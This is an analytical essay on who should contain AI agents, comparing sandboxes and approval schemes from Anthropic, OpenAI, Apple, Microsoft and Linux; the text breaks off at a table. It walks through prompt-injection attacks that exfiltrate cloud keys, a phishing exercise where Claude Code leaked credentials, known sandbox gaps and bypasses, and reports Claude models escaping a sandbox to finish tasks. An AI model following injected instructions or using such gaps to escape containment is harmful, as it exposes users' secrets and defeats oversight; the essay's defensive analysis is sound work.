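# Who should contain AI agents: model vendors, operating systems or independent tools

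## What a containment boundary is and who can own it

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it act, such as by editing a file, running a command or sending a request over a network. Agents need this access to do their work. A coding agent, for example, is not much use if it cannot open files or run tests. But the same access lets a mistaken or manipulated agent delete those files or send them to a stranger. Containment means limiting what an agent can reach or do, whatever it tries. The company that makes the model, the maker of the operating system or an independent supplier can build this limit. The choice between them is partly about engineering and partly about power, because whoever controls the limit has a say in which agents can work on a machine and on what terms.

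### From a model's output to an action

A large language model (LLM) on its own only produces output, usually text. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) uses the programmer Simon Willison's definition of an agent: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." In the paper's account, an ordinary program called the agent runtime waits for an event, such as a message from the user. It combines that message, the earlier conversation, any stored memory and a description of the available tools into one list of text, and passes the list to the model. The model returns a structured reply. If the reply is a tool call, such as a command with its arguments, the runtime parses it, runs it, appends the result to the list and sends the list back to the model. The loop stops when the model signals that the task is complete or the runtime reaches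 its step limit.

Every action therefore passes through ordinary software that can block it before it happens, and containment depends on this. The loop also explains prompt injection, in which text that reaches an agent steers it into doing what its user did not want. The user's request and the contents of a web page that a tool has fetched end up in the same list, and as Pirch and colleagues point out, current models cannot reliably separate instructions from data. Six government cyber agencies name web search as one route for such an attack in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026).

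Training is one defence, which works by changing what a model tends to do. *How we contain Claude across products*, an engineering account by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports that prompt injection attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 in a benchmark succeeded about 0.1% of the time on single attempts, and 5–6% of the time after 100 attempts that adapted to the model's responses. Those rates are low, but an attacker can keep trying. Some attacks also give a trained model nothing to notice, because the request comes from the user. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into launching the company's coding agent, Claude Code, with a prompt that looked like routine set-up work. One step told Claude to read a file of cloud credentials and post the contents to an outside address, and it did so in 24 of 25 runs.

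Asking a person to approve each step is another defence, but it depends on how carefully the person checks each one. Anthropic's users approved roughly 93% of permission prompts.

Containment protects data without relying on anyone's judgement during an attack. If the agent cannot read the credentials file, or the network blocks the outside address, the credentials do not leak even if the model is deceived. But a boundary cannot distinguish good uses of permitted access from bad ones, so containment offers no protection once the rules allow both the file and the destination.

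### What boundaries use

Most boundaries rely on a few parts of an ordinary computer. A process is a running program with its own memory, which other processes cannot normally read. The kernel is the core of the operating system, and a process must send it a request, known as a system call, to open a file, use a device or reach the network. That makes the kernel a natural enforcement point, a place where software or hardware checks an action against the rules and allows or blocks it. A sandbox is a restricted environment in which a program can reach only what the rules list. A virtual machine isolates a program further by running it on a simulated computer with its own kernel, which a layer called a hypervisor separates from the real computer. Egress control checks outgoing network traffic, usually through a proxy (a go-between program) with a list of allowed destinations.

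Claude Code's sandbox combines several of these. According to Anthropic's documentation, a sandboxed command on Linux runs in a separate network space with no outside connection except through a proxy, which checks the requested hostname against the list. On a Mac, Apple's sandbox framework, Seatbelt, enforces the corresponding restrictions.

*I don't want AI agents controlling my laptop* (Alpert, 2025) argues that the permissions in desktop operating systems separate the wrong things to contain an agent. User accounts are a real security boundary, but in practice people do all their work under one account, so an agent running there can access nearly everything the person can. Alpert, a developer, found no good way to keep an agent out of a password manager, a bank account and a credentials file while giving it the rest of the machine. Claude Code's settings now let users block sandboxed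 commands from accessing named credential files, which closes part of that gap for one product.

### The reference monitor and the trusted computing base

The usual test of an enforcement point comes from *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a panel's report to the US Air Force, which had asked how people with different security clearances could safely share one computer. The panel assumed a malicious user with a legitimate account who could run any program. Pirch and colleagues similarly treat the model inside an agent as wholly untrusted.

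Anderson proposed the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what that user may do. It has to meet three requirements. It must be tamper-proof, since otherwise an attacker could change it. It must always be invoked. If the system suspends the check for some group of programs, those programs become part of the security mechanism and have to meet the same standard. It must also be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, because otherwise nobody can know that the check works in every case.

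Anderson applied these requirements to a Honeywell computer and its operating system, GCOS III. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But to read or write a file, the program called on the operating system, most of which ran with that confinement switched off, so the check was not always invoked. The operating system did not qualify as the monitor either, because with its supporting software it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, too many to verify, and testers had already broken into it.

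The three requirements are still in the US government's catalogue of security controls. CSF Tools' *AC-25*, a copy of the catalogue entry, repeats them almost word for word. But none of the catalogue's baselines, including the one for high-impact systems, contains the control.

Agents have the same difficulties as GCOS III. Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands. The agent's built-in tools for reading files and fetching web pages run outside it under separate permission rules, so a sandbox setting that stops a shell command from reading a file does not stop the built-in Read tool. To put one boundary around everything, a user has to run the whole agent inside a container, a virtual machine or Anthropic's separate sandbox runtime. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe another way to miss a check, in which a system evaluates permissions once, at start-up, and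 then relies on the stored answer. An attacker can exploit this after circumstances have changed.

The sandbox also blocks commands from writing to Claude Code's own settings files, because a command that edited them could grant itself more access.

Every mainstream desktop kernel is far larger than Anderson had in mind. Anthropic's engineers rely on a weaker kind of assurance, preferring hypervisors and system-call filters that have survived years of attack to anything they might write themselves.

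A boundary's trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly for the boundary to hold. NIST's *trusted computing base (TCB)*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency, formally defines it as all the protection mechanisms in a system, including hardware and firmware, that together enforce a security policy. For the Claude Code sandbox on a Mac, the base includes Apple's hardware and kernel, Seatbelt, Anthropic's proxy, and the code that turns a user's settings into sandbox rules. A customer who distrusts one of the two companies cannot simply leave out its parts. An independent tool on the same Mac could replace Anthropic's parts but would still depend on Apple's.

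A virtual machine can take some software out of the trusted computing base. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, runs code in a virtual machine. Two of Cowork's six main isolation mechanisms are outside that machine's kernel, so they would hold even if the agent took complete control inside it.

### Five jobs, several hands

Different parties often own different parts of a containment boundary. In working products, the boundary consists of at least five jobs: writing the policy, enforcing it, granting exceptions, keeping the log, and updating or certifying the enforcer.

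The policy is the set of written rules for which files, network addresses and actions an agent may use. NIST's *Glossary* separates it from the component that decides whether a request complies and from the enforcement point that applies the decision, so one party can write the rules and another can build the enforcement. In Claude Code, a developer sets the rules, but an employer can override nearly all of them through managed settings, which Anthropic says can be delivered by device-management software, a file or a server. OpenAI's *Managed configuration* similarly distinguishes requirements that users of Codex, the company's coding agent, cannot override from defaults that they can change. The customer's administrators set both. If neither an employer nor a user has changed any settings, the policy consists of the settings the model vendor shipped. Claude Code's sandbox, for example, is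 off by default, and even when it is on, sandboxed commands can read credential files unless someone lists those files as blocked.

The company whose software enforces a boundary often has no part in setting the policy. For example, the first version of Cowork ran inside a virtual machine, using Apple's hypervisor on Macs and Microsoft's on Windows. The user chose which folder the agent could access, an administrator could restrict that choice, and Apple's or Microsoft's software kept the agent away from the rest of the disk.

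Whoever grants exceptions can undo the policy one request at a time, so exceptions deserve more attention than they get. When a command fails inside Claude Code's sandbox, the agent may ask to run it again outside. Depending on the mode, the user or a separate classifier model decides, the command runs automatically, or the program refuses. OpenAI (2026) describes an "auto-review" feature in Codex that sends requests to cross the sandbox boundary to a second agent, which can approve low-risk actions, and high-risk ones if the user has given enough authorisation. Here the operating system may enforce the boundary while the vendor's model decides when to open it. By contrast, in the first version of Cowork, no process outside the virtual machine had the authority to grant an exception, so nobody could get one through persuasion. Anthropic later moved the agent's control loop out of the virtual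 machine, because any failure at start-up had left the product unusable, but kept code execution inside.

An agent that can edit the log can hide what it did. The six agencies advise operators to isolate agents in environments where they have no write access to logs, and to prohibit them from changing their own privileges. But Pirch and colleagues tampered with the log files of three of the four open-source agents they tested. Custody also matters because different logs record different things. OpenAI lets customers export Codex's records of prompts, approvals and blocked connections to their own systems. OpenAI's security staff read these records alongside alerts from endpoint security software, which show that a process started or a file changed but seldom why.

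The fifth job is the easiest to overlook, because an update to the enforcer can change what a policy means without anyone editing the policy. Before version 2.1.285 of Claude Code, a project's settings file could turn the retry outside the sandbox back on after the user had turned it off in their personal settings. From that version on, the project file cannot override the user's refusal. The change favoured the user, but the vendor made it. Anderson pointed out in 1972 that when the manufacturer maintains the software, the customer cannot certify that nobody has inserted a "trap door", a concealed way around the controls. The panel wanted cleared staff to write the security functions in a secure environment. Anthropic has instead published the source code of its sandbox runtime, which lets outsiders inspect it, though they have to repeat the inspection for each release.

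### The three candidates

A model vendor is the company that makes the model and usually the agent product around it, such as Anthropic or OpenAI. An operating-system vendor makes the system the agent runs on, such as Apple (macOS), Microsoft (Windows) or Google (Android). An independent tool is containment or monitoring software whose supplier makes neither the model nor the operating system it is used with. Pirch and colleagues call one family of these tools "wrappers" because they run an existing agent inside a secure environment without rewriting it. Docker Sandbox works with any agent, while NemoClaw, which the chipmaker Nvidia released in March 2026, wraps a popular open-source agent called OpenClaw. Nvidia also publishes models, so NemoClaw is not independent in this sense when the agent inside it uses one of them.

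The list omits employers and individual users because they rarely build enforcement software, but they do hold some of the five jobs, especially policy.

The categories overlap, since Microsoft, Google and Apple each make an operating system and offer their own AI models or assistants. Each could use the same kernel to restrict its own agents and its rivals' agents, and could set different rules for the two. There can be a technical case for such control, as Alpert argues that nobody can properly restrict an agent to chosen websites without controlling the browser. That control would also let a browser maker favour its own agent.

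### A running example

An example makes the candidates easier to compare. A developer asks a coding agent to update a dependency, a library written by other people that the developer's program uses. The agent runs on the developer's laptop, under the developer's account. It opens the library's web page to find out what has changed in the new version.

An attacker has placed instructions in that page, hidden from human visitors and written to look like another step of the upgrade. They tell the agent to open the file containing the developer's cloud account keys and send its contents to a server the attacker controls. The attacker has no other access to the laptop. The developer asked only for the update and has not read the page.

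## Containment built by the model vendor

Anthropic contains Claude differently in each of its three main products, depending on where the agent runs and whether a typical user could judge what it is about to do. Anthropic wanted protection against careless users, outside attackers and the model itself, which sometimes takes harmful steps that nobody requested. For example, Claude models have escaped a sandbox to complete a task. In Anthropic's experience, more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding ways around restrictions, so better training does not remove the need for containment.

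### claude.ai: a container on Anthropic's servers

Claude can write and run code in claude.ai. The code runs on Anthropic's servers in a container, a sandbox with its own view of files and processes. An open-source program called gVisor handles the code's system calls, so the code has little direct contact with the server's kernel. The files disappear when the session ends.

Because none of this code runs on the user's computer, the boundary mainly protects Anthropic's servers and keeps customers' code separate. Enforcement does not depend on the user approving commands, so an attacker cannot get past it by tricking the user into granting an exception. But this design also prevents Claude from reaching the user's own files or keeping a workspace between sessions.

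### Claude Code: approvals first, then a sandbox

A coding agent on a laptop needs the user's files. When Claude Code launched, it could read them freely but had to ask before writing a file, running a command or using the network. Anthropic thought this would work because the average user was a developer, who could read a shell command and understand its risks. Within weeks it saw approval fatigue, meaning that the more requests people received, the less attention they paid to each.

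The 93% approval rate comes from Anthropic's records of how people used the product. It is weak evidence of fatigue on its own, since most of those requests may have deserved approval. The share of dangerous requests that people approved would be more informative. CodeReport Global's *AI Coding Agent Permissions* (2026) comes a little closer to measuring this with a survey of 203 people who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% still often approved at least one kind of action without close review. These results are self-reported and do not show how many of the approvals did harm.

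In Anthropic's usage data, experienced users auto-approved actions about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupted the agent more often. They seem to watch for the agent going off course instead of checking each step. Anthropic doubts that this kind of supervision will keep working as commands become more complicated and people run several agents at once.

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes a sandbox around shell commands that limits both file and network access, because either limit fails without the other. A command with unrestricted network access could send out any secret it can read, and one with unrestricted file access could change the system to gain network access. The file limits apply to each command and every program it starts. The network proxy runs outside the sandbox and also handles requests for new destinations.

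Commands that stay inside the sandbox's boundary can run without a permission prompt. Anthropic reports that the sandbox cut these prompts by 84% in internal testing, but this figure does not measure how many attacks it stops.

Anthropic has published code called the Sandbox Runtime, which other developers can use to restrict any program, including a competitor's agent or an MCP server (a program that connects an agent to extra tools).

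Anthropic's documentation lists gaps in the sandbox. By default, the proxy relies on the hostname a command supplies and does not inspect encrypted traffic, so a program may be able to disguise where it is connecting. Some common tools, including the container software Docker, do not work in the sandbox. Developers can exclude these tools from it, but the tools then run with the developer's full access. If the sandbox cannot start, for example because a component is missing, Claude Code by default runs commands without it, though a setting can make the program exit instead.

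Exceptions are the weakest part of this design. A process outside the sandbox decides whether to sandbox each command, and Anthropic acknowledges that a persuasive injected prompt or a tired user's click can cause that process to run a command without the sandbox.

### Cowork: a virtual machine

Cowork is for office work, and Anthropic did not expect its users to judge shell commands. The company concluded that when users lack the expertise to approve an exception, administrators should set a boundary that is always on. In Cowork, the hypervisor provides that boundary.

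The virtual machine can access only two folders on the disk, the one that the user shares and Claude's own settings folder. Cowork can share files as read-only, read-write, or read-write without permission to delete. A link inside the shared folder can point to a file elsewhere, so the software has to follow the link and then check where it leads. The user's credentials stay in the host computer's password store, and the virtual machine receives a one-session token with narrower rights.

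Anthropic judged that moving the agent's control loop out of the virtual machine had little effect on security, because the code the agent runs is still inside. But local MCP servers moved out as well. They had been hard to audit in the virtual machine, and some needed to work with programs on the host. They now run like any other software a person installs, and administrators decide which to allow. Each server a user adds can give Claude access beyond the shared folder, so the strength of the boundary depends on which servers are chosen. The isolation also created a problem for employers, whose security software could not monitor activity inside the virtual machine.

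### OpenAI's Codex

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, also combines a sandbox with rules about when to ask. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, commands on a laptop run in a sandbox that the operating system enforces. They can write only to the project folder and temporary folders, and they have no network access. Even within the project, the version history and Codex's own settings are read-only. If Codex needs to go beyond these limits, it asks the user. By default, web searches use an index that OpenAI maintains instead of fetching live pages. OpenAI says this reduces exposure to prompt injection but still advises users to treat the results as untrusted.

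Codex's sandbox took longer to arrive on Windows. OpenAI engineer Wiesen writes in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that Codex had no sandbox there in September 2025, so users had to either approve nearly every command or give the agent full access. Wiesen found that none of Microsoft's existing isolation tools suited an agent that has to use a developer's real files and programs.

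OpenAI therefore built its own sandbox. The first version discouraged network use by changing settings that most developer tools follow, but a program could ignore them and connect anyway. Wiesen judged this too weak against hostile code. The current design runs commands under separate Windows accounts, and the Windows firewall blocks all outgoing traffic from one of them. Setting this up requires an administrator's permission, which OpenAI had hoped to avoid. *Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, 2026) covers the sandbox on Windows, macOS and Linux, and a command for running other programs in it, such as an MCP server.

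OpenAI had the same problem with approvals. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) argue that frequent requests make people less safe, because frustrated users switch to full access and lose the sandbox. They propose auto-review instead, and illustrate it with 10,000 actions from internal use at OpenAI. The sandbox allowed 9,280 of these without review, and the other 720 went to the reviewing agent, which approved 713. After the seven refusals, Codex found a safer way to continue in four cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three.

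Cutting interruptions from 720 to three is a large gain in convenience, but it does not show whether any of the 713 approvals were mistakes. An approval rate of 99% is no easier to interpret than Anthropic's 93%. The sandbox provided most of the containment in this example, since more than nine in ten actions never reached any reviewer.

Both companies also offer coding agents that run on their own servers. Codex cloud runs each job in two phases. During the set-up phase, it can use the network to install the software the project needs. OpenAI then removes any secrets the customer supplied for set-up, and the agent works offline in the second phase unless the customer has enabled internet access. Claude Code on the web keeps the real credential for the code-hosting service GitHub in a proxy outside the sandbox, and gives the agent a limited credential that works only with the proxy. Before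 passing on a change, the proxy checks that the change is going to the permitted branch of the project.

### What is on by default

Coding agents now commonly come with a sandbox. *Agenten-Sandbox* (Cornelißen, 2026) lists Copilot, Claude Code, Codex and Cursor among the products that have one built in. The two vendors differ on whether the sandbox is on by default. The table compares the defaults on a user's own computer, and its information on Claude Code comes from Anthropic's current documentation, *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*.

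| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox around commands | Off | On |
| Native Windows | No sandbox; users need a Linux environment inside Windows | OpenAI's own sandbox |
| What a sandboxed command can read | Most of the machine, including credential files | Almost any file |
| Where a sandboxed command can write | Project and temporary folders | Project and temporary folders |
| Network access for a sandboxed command | Through a proxy, with an allowed list that starts empty | None |
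| Who decides on exceptions | A classifier model on Pro, Max and Team plans | The user |

The classifier in the last row is recent. Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that new sessions on those three plans would start in auto mode from 14 August 2026, unless the user had already set a different default. In auto mode, a model reviews the agent's actions. Anthropic said that in its tests the classifier had caught more dangerous commands than manual review.

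Auto mode may well be better than a tired person clicking "approve", but it evaluates each action without limiting what the agent can reach. In May Anthropic reported that auto mode blocked about 0.4% of harmless commands and missed about 17% of "overeager" ones, in which the agent does more than it should. Anthropic described auto mode as one layer of defence inside a sandbox, "not a substitute for one". Yet subscribers who keep the default settings now have the classifier but no sandbox.

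Codex has the safer defaults, although its sandbox also leaves credential files readable. It protects those files mainly by blocking network access, and the user removes that block by switching to full access.

### Where Anthropic's containment failed

Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outside researchers reported several vulnerabilities in Claude Code, three of which had a common cause. A project folder can contain settings for Claude Code, including commands for it to run automatically. Claude Code read these settings as it started, before asking whether the user trusted the folder. A developer who only wanted to look at a stranger's project could therefore end up running the stranger's command. In Anderson's terms, the check was not always invoked, because commands could run before it. Claude Code now reads the settings only after the user consents.

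Another failure involved Anthropic's own servers, which the proxy let Cowork reach because Cowork needs them to function. An outside researcher showed that instructions hidden in a file could lead Claude to upload other files from the shared folder to an attacker's Anthropic account. The attack did not breach the virtual machine, and the proxy correctly recognised an approved destination. The mistake was in Anthropic's policy, which treated the approved addresses as safe even though each one gave the agent every function available there, including uploads to other people's accounts.

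Anthropic added a second proxy, which forwards a request to Anthropic's servers only if the request carries that virtual machine's session token. This check has to happen on the user's computer because the servers cannot tell a Cowork request from any other customer's. But the new proxy runs inside the virtual machine, so it presumably would not stop an agent that had taken complete control there.

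In the internal phishing exercise, researchers ran one prompt 25 times, and the attack succeeded 24 times. This result measures how reliably that prompt worked on Claude, not how often such an attack would succeed across a company, which would depend on how many employees ran the prompt. Anthropic adds that a human contractor with the same script would have done the same thing.

Anthropic's record supports its preference for long-tested components. Across its products, gVisor, the hypervisors and the Linux filter on system calls all held, while the parts its engineers wrote around them failed. The comparison is not quite fair, though, because the older parts do a general job, such as keeping one machine's memory separate from another's, while the new parts have to define what a particular agent may do for a particular person. Nobody had a tested version of that to reuse. An operating-system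 maker or independent supplier would also have to write new code for it, and I expect that code would fail in similar ways at first.

### What the vendor can do that others cannot

A vendor knows what its agent is trying to do. Codex's reviewing agent receives the proposed action and recent context, including what the user has authorised. Endpoint security software seldom has that context. In Claude Code and Cowork, tool calls pass through proxies that can inspect a web page or document before its text reaches the model. An outsider could build something similar, but the vendor already controls how text reaches the model. The fix for Cowork's leak also required inside knowledge, because it used the session token that Anthropic issues to each virtual machine.

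Vendors can also act quickly. OpenAI did not wait for Microsoft to produce a suitable sandbox for Windows, and Anthropic changes Claude Code's sandbox often. But frequent changes mean that customers have to keep checking what their settings do. Before version 2.1.260, for instance, Claude Code's strict sandbox setting applied in every session to commands that users typed themselves. Those commands now run outside the sandbox in most sessions, according to Anthropic's documentation.

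Openness is another advantage of vendor containment, but only when vendors choose it. Outsiders can read the code for Anthropic's Sandbox Runtime and the default policy that OpenAI's reviewing agent follows. They cannot similarly inspect the models that apply the rules, so the part that grants exceptions is harder to check than the part that enforces the boundary.

### Why the vendor's word is not enough

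Nearly all the performance figures for these systems come from the companies that sell them, which choose what to measure and when to publish. Anthropic measured its own approval rate, reduction in prompts and classifier accuracy. OpenAI tested auto-review on its own set of dangerous actions and decided that the results were good enough for its staff. This doesn't make the figures wrong, and Anthropic's account of its failures is unusually frank.

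A vendor can also overstate what its product does. When Anthropic introduced the sandbox in 2025, it wrote that even a successful prompt injection would be "fully isolated". Anthropic now warns in its documentation that the sandbox "is not a complete isolation boundary". The later wording is more accurate, given the sandbox's gaps.

Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, found a similar dependence in a study of how governments might regulate AI models in use. Of 20 possible mechanisms for monitoring, verification and enforcement, 15 already had a technical basis in commercial products, but Ansari found that this readiness depended on cooperation from the company deploying the model. The study is mainly about regulation, but a customer who relies on a vendor's sandbox also assumes that the vendor will cooperate.

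Coverage is a more practical problem. Willison (2026), in *External sandboxes for coding agents*, points out that the automatic checks in Claude Code and Codex are features of those products and depend on a model judging each action correctly. They don't protect someone who runs a cheaper model in another agent, and Willison considers such models easier to deceive. Willison was announcing sandboxes that work with any agent, so this is partly a case for an alternative, but it is still a fair description of what a customer gets. A company whose staff use four coding agents has four sets of rules to maintain, and a mistake in any of them can expose the same files. The Sandbox Runtime could cover all four, but the company would have to set it up around the other vendors' products.

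Finally, a vendor has to keep its own servers reachable, because the agent cannot work without its model. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* tells developers to restrict outgoing traffic to approved addresses, including those that its own software requires. In OpenAI's example of its internal rules for Codex, the network policy automatically allows every address under openai.com. Cowork's leak shows why such an entry needs as much scrutiny as any other. An independent tool would have the same problem if it put the whole agent inside a sandbox. One solution is to run the control loop outside the sandbox, where it can contact the model, and give the commands inside no route to the vendor. The problem depends more on the sandbox's design than on who builds it, but a vendor may be slower than an outsider to see its own address as a risk.

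### The dependency update

Suppose the developer in the running example has a Pro subscription and uses Claude Code with its default settings. The agent reads the library's web page, including the hidden instructions. Claude may recognise them as an attack and ignore them. If it does not, the classifier reviews what the agent does next and should block any attempt to send cloud keys to an unknown server, because that looks dangerous whatever the explanation. If the classifier also makes a mistake, Claude Code has no boundary left to stop the keys from leaving.

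With the sandbox on, a shell command can still read the keys unless the developer has blocked that file. The attacker's server is not on the proxy's allowed list, so the classifier decides whether to permit the connection in auto mode, and the developer decides in manual mode. A developer expecting the update to download something might approve an unfamiliar address. A stricter setting refuses every unlisted address without asking. The developer would also need to turn off retries outside the sandbox and restrict the built-in file and web tools, which follow separate rules.

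Codex starts with its sandbox on and the network off, so a command that reads secret keys can't send them over the network. But a software update usually involves a download, which the developer has to allow. Approving only that command is fairly safe if the developer reads it first, but turning on network access for the whole session is much riskier. According to OpenAI's mid-2026 documentation, that setting allowed connections to any address unless the developer had also enabled a separate proxy with a list of permitted addresses.

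The hosted versions protect the keys best because the agent doesn't run on the laptop where the key file is stored. Codex cloud can download the new library during set-up and then go offline before the agent starts work. Even if the agent followed the hidden instructions, it would find no cloud keys to steal unless the developer had put a copy in the project. The agent does need the project's source code to edit it, so the code could still leak if the developer had given the agent internet access.

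## Containment enforced by the operating system

Claude Code and Codex depend on the operating system to block forbidden actions. On a laptop, the vendor's code sets the restrictions and the kernel applies them. An operating-system maker could go further by supplying a ready-made container for agents, giving each agent its own account, or imposing one set of limits on every agent on a machine. Microsoft has started work on all three. Apple's June 2026 guidance mainly covered agents inside apps and Siri.

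### One file request, step by step

Suppose a web page has misled an agent on a Linux laptop, and the agent runs a shell command to print the developer's cloud keys.

1. The agent runtime starts a new process for the command, under the developer's account. Before the command's own code runs, a launcher attaches the sandbox's restrictions to the process, which cannot remove them afterwards.
2. The command asks to open the key file. It places a number identifying the request, and the file's location, where the kernel expects them. It then executes a special processor instruction, which switches the processor to a privileged mode and jumps to a fixed entry point in the kernel.
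3. The kernel runs any system-call filter attached to the process. The filter allows requests to open files, because almost every program makes them.
4. The kernel follows the file's path, folder by folder and through any links, until it reaches the actual file.
5. The kernel compares the file's permissions with the account the process runs under. The developer owns the file, so this check passes.
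6. The kernel consults the sandbox's file rules. If they allow the file, the command receives a handle, a number it can use to read the contents. If they do not, the command receives a "permission denied" error.

Without a sandbox, the check in step 6 does not happen, and the command prints the keys.

When the kernel refuses to open a file, the runtime passes the error back to the model, which may try another way to read it, such as copying the file or opening it through a link. Both need the kernel to open the same file, so both fail. Any program that the command starts inherits the same restrictions. A filter that only searched commands for the file's name would be much easier to evade.

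The kernel makes this check when a program opens a file, and the handle keeps working until the program closes it. A launcher therefore has to close its own sensitive files before it starts a command, or the command may inherit access to them.

### Linux: seccomp, Landlock and namespaces

Linux has separate mechanisms for several of these steps. Seccomp is the system-call filter in step 3. It can distinguish one kind of request from another, but it receives a file's path only as a memory address, so it cannot allow one file and refuse another. Sandboxes use it to block whole kinds of request, such as inspecting another process's memory, which also reduces the amount of kernel code an attacker can try to exploit.

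Landlock, part of the kernel since 2021, supplies file rules like those in step 6. A program lists the folders it needs and what it may do in each, then gives up access to everything else. Later rules can tighten the restrictions but never loosen them. Landlock can also limit network connections, but only by port number, so it cannot allow one website and block another.

Namespaces give a process its own view of part of the system. If a command's view of the disk leaves out the developer's home folder, step 4 fails because the key file does not exist in that view. Similarly, Claude Code uses a network namespace with no outside connection to force traffic through its proxy.

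On Linux, an ordinary program can use seccomp and Landlock without an administrator's help, and on many systems it can also create namespaces. A model vendor, an employer or an independent supplier can therefore build an agent sandbox without anyone's permission. Some distributions restrict namespaces for ordinary users because attackers have used them to reach kernel bugs, so sandboxes that need namespaces may require extra set-up. The kernel also has no built-in policy for agents, so someone still has to decide which folders a coding agent needs.

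### macOS: Seatbelt and privacy permissions

macOS contains agents mainly through Seatbelt. A sandbox profile lists which files, network connections and system services a process may use, and the kernel checks each request against it. Child processes inherit the profile.

Claude Code and Codex apply their profiles through the sandbox-exec command. Apple's manual has marked this command as deprecated for years, which means Apple discourages its use and may remove it. Apple directs developers instead to App Sandbox, which requires them to declare an app's permissions in advance and sign them along with the app. That suits a photo editor better than a coding agent, which needs access to different folders for each project and has to run whatever tools the project uses.

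Microsoft has the same dependence on Apple. *MXC Internals* (Holmwood, 2026), an independent study of the source code for Microsoft's agent containers, found that their Mac version also uses Seatbelt, through a related function that Apple has deprecated too. Apple is unlikely to remove the underlying kernel mechanism, because its own software relies on it. But Apple could still withdraw the command or change the profile language, and the vendors would then have to rebuild their Mac sandboxes on Apple's schedule.

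macOS also has privacy permissions for each app. The system asks the user before an app can open the Documents folder or use the camera, for example. These permissions do little to contain a coding agent in a terminal. macOS usually treats a command as part of the terminal app that started it, so an agent can use whatever access the developer once gave the terminal. Cloud key files also tend to sit in hidden folders that these permissions do not cover.

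### Apple's advice to app developers

*Secure your app* (2026), a session on prompt injection at Apple's June developer conference, describes two kinds of harm. An attacker might change the details of an action the user wanted, such as the recipient of a message, or make the agent take a different action. The session calls prompt injection an active research area and recommends starting with fixed checks, because developers can audit these more easily than defences that depend on how a model behaves. One such defence, marking outside text as untrusted, may help a model ignore hidden instructions, but an attacker can write text that overcomes the marking.

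The session covered two ways of building agent features, and the operating system has a different role in each. With the Foundation Models framework, a developer builds an agent inside an app. The framework can run the developer's code before every tool call, and if that code reports an error, the tool does not run. Apple's example asks the user to confirm before the agent orders tea. The framework guarantees that the check runs, but users depend on each app's developer to write sensible checks.

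With App Intents, apps offer actions to Siri, and Apple's system checks each action before Siri carries it out. Apple assigns risk information to each standard type of action. The system combines this information with the current situation and asks the user to confirm if the risk is high. It sometimes asks for confirmation even for setting a timer, because an attacker could put instructions in the timer's label, and Siri might read them later while listing the timers. Apple also sets minimum rules for what Siri can do on a locked phone. Developers can make these rules stricter, but an app with weaker ones will not build.

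App Intents lets the operating system identify an action's purpose better than it could at the kernel level. Apple's system receives a request to delete a photo labeled as such, while the kernel handles only the resulting file changes. However, the check covers only actions that apps have offered to Siri, so a shell command from Claude Code bypasses it. Frequent confirmations can also cause approval fatigue.

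### Windows: an account for the agent

In October 2025, Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* introduced separate standard accounts for agents, called agent accounts, so that an agent acting on someone's behalf is not treated as that person. The agent works alongside the user in an "agent workspace" with its own desktop and has limited access to the user's activity. Microsoft built these features for its own agent, Copilot Actions, and left them off unless the user turned on an experimental setting.

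Giving an agent its own account addresses Alpert's complaint that an agent running under a person's account can reach nearly everything the person can. Windows already keeps each account's private files from other accounts, so the agent starts without access to the user's private files. Codex's Windows sandbox also uses this separation.

### Microsoft Execution Containers

Microsoft previewed a more general system, Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), on 2 June 2026, and released version 1.0 on 7 October. MXC is open-source software that developers build into their agents. A developer writes a policy listing the files, network destinations and other resources that a piece of code needs, and MXC enforces it with the operating system's own mechanisms. The same policy format works on Windows, macOS and Linux.

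Microsoft's October announcement, *Microsoft Execution Containers* (2026), gives the example of an agent updating a website. The agent needs to edit the site's code and read the production server's configuration, but it should not change that configuration, even if that looks like the quickest way to finish. Microsoft argues that an agent cannot be its own security authority, so the policy has to stay outside the agent's control. A developer can use MXC to contain only the code a model generates, or individual tools, or the whole agent.

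**Process isolation** is the lighter form of containment, meant for coding agents that need to respond quickly. Holmwood traced how it worked on Windows in the June code. MXC uses AppContainer, an existing Windows feature that starts a program with almost no access and adds specific permissions. MXC first creates the program's process in a suspended state, leaving out the parent program's environment variables, where developers often keep passwords and keys. It then limits things like the clipboard and simulated keyboard input before the program starts running. Claude Code's start-up vulnerabilities came from applying limits after code had already started running.

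The June version enforced file restrictions differently on different computers. On recent enough versions of Windows, MXC could pass the whole policy to the operating system in a single call. Otherwise, the standard version edited the permissions on the user's real files and reversed the edits afterwards. Holmwood found a lot of code that existed only to undo these edits after a crash. A developer who tested a policy on one laptop could not assume that another laptop enforced it the same way.

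**Session isolation** runs the agent under a separate Windows account. According to Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026), it separates the agent from the user's desktop, clipboard and input devices, and suits long-running work. The first release supported only sessions without an interactive desktop.

According to Holmwood, Windows creates an account for the agent, MXC shares the chosen folders with it, the agent runs, and Windows deletes the account afterward. By default, the agent cannot read the user's profile or saved secrets. But the published code did not show what else the account could reach, because that depended on a Windows component Microsoft had not yet released.

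Sharing a folder also gave access to everything inside it, so sharing a whole drive would have exposed far more than a developer probably intended. Microsoft added an emergency filter to drop requests for drives and major system folders. The filter compared the text of each path, so a link or an abbreviated folder name could get past it, according to comments in its code. Links posed a similar problem for Cowork's shared folder.

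### Which containers were ready

MXC calls each isolation method a backend. The table gives their status in June, according to documentation that Microsoft published with the code.

| Backend | How it isolates code | Status in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Process container (Windows) | Restricted process in the user's session | Stable |
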